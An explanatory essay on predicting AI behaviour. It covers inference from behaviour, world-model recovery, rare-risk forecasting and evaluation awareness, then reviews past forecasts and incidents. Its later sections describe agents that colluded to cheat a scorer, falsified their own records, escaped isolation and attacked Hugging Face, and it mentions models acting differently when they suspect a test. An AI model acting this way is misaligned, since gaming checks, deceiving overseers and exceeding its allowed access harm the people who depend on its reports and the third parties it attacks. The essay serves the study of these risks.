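Approximate grounding lets the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1. The proxy is the AI's own idea of health, which counts patients who have recovered as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement about those patients would give −0.6 rather than −0.4, because observers wouldn't know how the AI judges patients who remain ill. If they knew nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds would be −1. This is a mathematical version of the problem of the robot and the red paint.

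In the fourth case, a hospital wants to use the AI for older patients, 90 per cent of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40 per cent of patients in training. Observers know the 90 per cent figure but not what else differs between the two groups. The bounds are for patients with high blood pressure, and the AI might be more predictable than these bounds suggest. In the last case, people tell the AI only that something has changed, and no record of its earlier behaviour can rule out any decision.

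Bellot and colleagues also considered agents that don't reliably notice small differences in utility. Observers can rule out a decision for such an agent only if an alternative is better by some minimum amount. However, observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make, as does independent knowledge of what causes what.

An AI's record of good results may also fail to show what it believes about harm. If one in three patients with low blood pressure recovers under each of two treatments, the AI could believe that the same patients recover under both, so that switching treatments makes no difference. It could also believe that different patients recover under each, so that switching them all to treatment 1 cures some but keeps as many others from recovering. Bellot and colleagues prove that we can only partly infer such beliefs from an AI's behaviour.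 They also prove that, under one common definition of fairness, behaviour can never show that the AI considers its own decisions even close to fair.

Their theory is also limited in practice because it assumes unlimited data and excludes feedback, in which two variables keep affecting each other. It also makes no use of what the AI says it would do. People could ask a language model, but they would then have to know whether it acts as it says.

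### Recovering a world model

Besides watching an agent, people can often test it. If it accepts goals from them, they can choose goals that reveal what it has learned about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this works for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks.

They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. Their agents receive goals made up of as many as n steps. An agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who knows which action the agent would choose for each goal can then calculate each probability P with an error of at most

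√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that force a choice between two outcomes. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times, and can aim for it to open either at most k times or more than k times. If the robot chooses "more than k" for every k below 70 and "at most k" for every k from 70 up, the door probably opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. The robot's choices depend on this number even though the robot never reports it.

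For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore have learned a great deal about how its environment works.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 51-step agent's implied estimate could be wrong by almost 0.007, nearly seven times the true value. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not have learned about unlikely events at all. It might therefore behave well for years and then respond very badly to a rare emergency.

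Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models of this world on average. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, which they proved can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

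People could use a recovered model to simulate plans that the agent had never carried out. The model might also contain facts that people didn't know. For example, a tenth-century reviewer with a model recovered from an air-conditioner engineer could learn that the machine cools a room, but might not learn why.

It could also help with the medical AI. If that AI could prescribe the second drug itself, people could give it goals that involve doing so, and its choices would show what it expected from each treatment. But Richens and colleagues point out that their kind of model usually doesn't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The model might therefore be wrong about changes the agent can't make itself.

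The main obstacle is that the method requires knowing the agent's goal. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive the world model from behaviour and a goal. Each requires two of the three to find the third. If people have only the behaviour of a system whose goal emerged in training, many combinations of goal and world model may fit that behaviour. For example, a man who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or may want shade and expect sun.

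Size is another problem, because the artificial world has only 2,000 probabilities to recover (20 × 5 × 20), while an environment that takes just 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10³⁰ possible states. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change. It proves that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with one.

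### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Most developers learn about their systems by testing them. One difficulty is that a safety test may use a few thousand questions, while the released model answers billions. A dangerous response that occurs once in a million questions will probably not appear in the test but will occur thousands of times after release.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate such risks before they appear. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each question has some probability of producing a particular harmful answer. This probability may be tiny for a question that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test. Researchers can measure it by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly for one specific answer.

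The most dangerous questions matter most, and Jones and colleagues found that their probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions. If Q(n) is the probability exceeded by only one question in n, then −log Q(n) is approximately a power of n. Suppose that one test question in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and that one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent has halved, and the rule predicts that it will halve again with each further factor of ten:

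| Rarity of the question | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions could therefore expect at least one of the 100,000 questions asked after release to produce the harmful answer often. Jones and colleagues fitted the rule to the ten questions in each test that were most likely to produce the harmful answer.

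They applied it to requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this figure was 72 per cent. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. Theirs were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test questions.

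Jones and colleagues also tested how developers' instructions affected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model might behave differently in a realistic task.

Small risks can also add up. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk of a large release could be high even though no single question was especially dangerous.

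This is a success in forecasting, but it concerns behaviour that people already know to look for. A developer has to specify a harmful answer before measuring its probability, so the method can't reveal threats that no one has imagined. It also assumes that the test questions and the later questions come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their questions in response to the model, and that people may use it in new ways. Their simulated releases were also at most a few thousand times the size of the test, whereas a real one could be millions of times larger.

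*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports another accurate forecast based on similar statistics, but it has the same limitation. The researchers randomly assigned 30 per cent of 7,725 questions to a test set and the rest to a simulated release. Random assignment makes the two sets alike, but nobody can guarantee that real users' questions will resemble a test set.

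### When a model suspects a test

A test differs from real use if the AI can tell them apart, even if the questions are identical. Evaluation awareness is an AI's ability to recognise that people are testing it. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, whether the AI thinks it is in a test is another variable that may affect its decisions. If it suspected a test every time we observed it, we can't use those observations alone to put any limit on what it might do when it doesn't suspect one.

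The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, in 96 per cent of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

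A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither has to change what it does. A model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test is called evaluation-invariant, and tests of it are still informative. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined a model's internal activity in Anthropic's own tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, this activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent Claude models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

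How often a model suspects it is being tested can greatly change how much evidence its good behaviour provides. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would make it misbehave in 5 per cent of tasks, and it completes 100 test tasks without misbehaving. If it never suspects a test, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.07 per cent. But if it suspects a test in 96 of the tasks, and always behaves well when it does, only the other four provide evidence, and the probability falls only to about 8.3 per cent.

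More tests could make up for this if the model sometimes failed to suspect it was being tested. With 10,000 tasks, about 400 would provide evidence, which is plenty in this example. But those 400 might be unusually simple or otherwise unlike the tasks that matter. If the model always recognised tests, none of the tasks would provide evidence.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. Either explanation fits the improvement, but the two imply different things about how the models will behave in real use, much as the two models of the medical AI do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be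 more common than the company believes.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions there have no real effects. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case from AISI's testing in which the model had targeted real people. In simulated versions of that test, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people, which shows why a model's statements may not predict its actions.

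Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in that case is weaker evidence, because a model with a hidden flaw might also behave well if it thought someone was checking.

Researchers can measure the effect of evaluation awareness more directly if they can change it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 models whose weights are public. The researchers found internal signals related to evaluation awareness and could alter them by changing the models' activity. If a model behaved the same way after its signals were altered, that would be some evidence that its behaviour does not depend on evaluation awareness. But the study's main conclusion is that evaluation awareness is not a single ability, so a test of one form might miss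 another.

Developers can also keep measuring after release, when the questions come from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking how the highest probability of a harmful answer rises, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. This reduces the problem of tests differing from real use, but it works only if people can stop the model before the first serious failure.

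## What people foresaw and missed in AI systems so far

People have been forecasting the behaviour of AI systems for years, and the outcomes of many of these forecasts are now known. The most accurate forecasts are about loss, a measure of a model's error that developers calculate during training.

### Loss and abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average surprise of the token that actually comes next, given the probabilities the model assigned. Bigger models have lower loss, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, summarise the usual pattern as a power law:

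loss ∝ N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.076. At that value, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, as long as the model also had enough data and computing power.

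OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction did not require knowing any of the sentences GPT-4 would write.

But someone who knows a model's loss doesn't know what it can do. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters sometimes did. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

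Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors in the digits are independent, steady progress on single digits looks like a leap:

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
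| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct still goes to the wrong account. To foresee a jump, a forecaster has to choose the right gradual measure in advance and know how fast it will rise. Before the jumps, most people expected larger models to get better at arithmetic but couldn't say when, so these abilities were mostly surprises of detail.

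Newer results show that a model's behaviour can change in ways that a smooth loss curve doesn't reveal. Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The loss on single steps followed a clear power law. When the models had to take many steps on their own, the larger ones got closer to the target, but random variation made up a larger share of their remaining error.

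Other changes are hard to foresee because nobody thinks of measuring them. In February 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then started giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers had not expected this. Of these cases, it is probably the closest to a threat no one imagined, although no one can prove that the idea had never occurred to anybody.

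### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

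Todd included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
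| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent until 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster one continued. He also forecast benchmark scores as if they rose by the same number of points each year. If scores instead double at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who saw the first rise and then predicted a rise from 10 to 12 over the same length of time would be far too low.

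The first reason also makes the misses weaker evidence than they seem. Several of them depended on whether the faster trend would last, so anyone who got that wrong would have predicted progress that was too slow in all of them. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and two were much too slow. That is a small sample from a period in which cautious forecasters were bound to do badly.

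The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, though formally validating the result could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027, so its success was a surprise of about 3.8 bits for him.

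However, the survey could include this possibility only because people had already imagined it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Experts had considered it and thought it unlikely, as they had with the refutation of the 3SUM assumption.

Some forecasts held up well. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Events have also moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* even underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised figure at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. A scenario can therefore be a good guide to the pace of events even if its story is wrong.

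### Breaking into a simulated network

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at computer security, where the ability itself is a threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether an AI can break into them without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, which represented a small, weakly defended network. AISI cautioned at the time that its simulations were easier targets than real networks.

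It then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with a security company. Earlier simulations had contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

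| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had foreseen this kind of ability, since it built the network to test for it, but expected the ability to arrive later. It also saw the models working in a new way, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and making or repairing their own tools.

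The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. There were also only 12 runs, and a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

AISI had been trying to forecast this kind of progress with a smooth measure, the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9. Newer models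 then outpaced the second estimate too. Using a smooth measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, didn't prevent surprise here, because the rate of growth changed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Zero Energy measured what models could do when people asked them to attack a network. In July 2026, without being asked, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

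OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, and in the process about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours they had worked out how to answer any of the tasks correctly. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they organised several projects to deceive or tamper with it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 of them joined it. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had the answers.

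Agents often took risks for the group. Some endangered their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, and agents with little of their budget left were pressured by others to volunteer. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, at least small tests of this succeeded.

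Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. But Greenblatt writes in a summary of the investigation that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Anyone who looked could therefore have found evidence that agents were misbehaving two months before the attack.

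### What was new about it

People had described the general kind of behaviour seen in the attack long before July 2026. In 2015, Yudkowsky imagined a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own transistors into a radio to win a game. In September 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its model o1 described a real case in which the target of a security task failed to start, and the model got the answer by finding an unintended way through the system running the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

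Evidence that people foresaw agents conspiring is weaker. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, many computer scientists who doubted an AI takeover would have said the world would get warning signs first, such as agents escaping and conspiring to hack websites. He wrote this two months after the attack, and could easily have remembered the old examples as closer to it than they were.

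The form of the attack surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators lists five things she had got wrong even after OpenAI's first announcement: the number of agents, how much they messaged each other, their motive, the sacrifices they made for the group and their effort to falsify records. Six months earlier, the typical published case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers.

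In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a member of the site's team wrote that people had long ago predicted the agents' behaviour in broad terms. But that person had not accurately predicted details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice themselves, or that it would happen as early as 2026. Another reader saw parallels in "The Terrarium", a story posted on the same site, in which agents put similar pressure on others that are running out of budget. If the story came first, someone had imagined this kind of pressure before it was observed.

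People had expected this kind of behaviour, but its form was mostly new to those who studied it, and it came earlier than many had thought likely. For OpenAI, it also fit Aven's description of an event that some people knew could happen but those responsible did not see coming. A broad warning was not enough to prevent it. Someone who expects agents to cheat may check each agent's work separately, which can miss a plan spread over hundreds of them.

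Cotra thinks the attack went more than halfway from earlier cases of cheating to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She later clarified that the six months apply only to the hidden operation, after some readers doubted that a takeover could follow so soon. This forecast can be checked in early 2027, though a well-hidden operation might go undetected.

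The account of the attack has gaps. The investigators could examine only a few days of events, and could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, and that model had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

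### Competent surprises and erratic ones

An agent can surprise people by pursuing a goal well, as AlphaGo did with move 37. It can also surprise them by making a mistake, such as deleting a folder for no reason, that it would not repeat if someone reran the task. The agent's next action is hard to predict in both cases, but only the competent agent will keep looking for a way past an obstacle.

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

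error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. They call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. Suppose three AI systems should each order 20 boxes of gloves for a clinic:

| What the system orders | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
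| 18 or 22, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 20 or 24, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The first two systems have the same total error but need different remedies. Averaging many orders gives about 20 for the second system but still gives 22 for the first.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. That could be because harder questions need more thought, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

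In tests of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Combining answers reduced variance as statistical theory predicts. If a model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3, its error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to about 0.09 and the error-incoherence to about 9 per cent. But an agent often can't take an action 32 times and average the results, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

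Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics soon disputed this. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical and everyday meanings of "incoherence", which are very different. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argued that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right. According to *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also combines failures that have different causes and different fixes.

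The first objection is the most serious. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, yet it almost always does nearly the same thing. Such a model could pursue a goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that we would be in a much better position with a model like this. That is true if bias is measured against what people really want. If it is measured against a flawed target, a low bias only shows that the model hits that target.

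In the Hugging Face attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in. If we score joining as 1 and staying out, the right choice, as 0, a 90 per cent joining rate gives an average of 0.9. Bias² is then 0.81 and variance 0.09, so the error-incoherence is only 10 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another, whereas Hägele and colleagues reran one model on the same task. Even so, hundreds of agents working for days towards one end don't look much like a series of random accidents.

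The study used tasks with well-defined right answers, but it raises the concern that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the goal of training badly. The agents in July pursued a passing score, which was a poor substitute for solving the task. When a task was impossible, a passing score could not mean that the agent had solved it.

### What weaker systems can show about stronger ones

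One case, in July 2026, was enough to refute the claim that separate agents would never organise themselves against their instructions. It doesn't show how often more capable agents would do this or how much damage they would cause, since better training could make it rarer and greater ability could make it more damaging.

In the forecasts Todd scored, people recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, but they won't necessarily keep doing so. Forecasters adjust after such errors and may overcorrect. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

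Measured trends may also fail to continue. Sohl-Dickstein expects them to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do, and people can check them against each new model. But the trend on the hardest questions comes from models far weaker than those of December 2026, and AISI's estimates of doubling time went out of date within months. A trend measured in tests could also be misleading when models recognise the tests.

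These cases don't show that people will at least have imagined every threat beforehand. Even if researchers picked five surprising incidents at random and found that people had imagined all of them, as many as 45 per cent of such incidents could be ones nobody had imagined. At that rate, the chance of picking five that people had imagined would still be about 5 per cent. The real cases are also far from random, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and understood.

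That excludes much of what the danger argument is about. The investigators could explain the agents' plans within days, so those plans didn't depend on facts people lack. A strongly uncontainable strategy would be harder to recognise in the records, and people might record it as an accident or not record it at all. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people. They falsified records to fool a scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.
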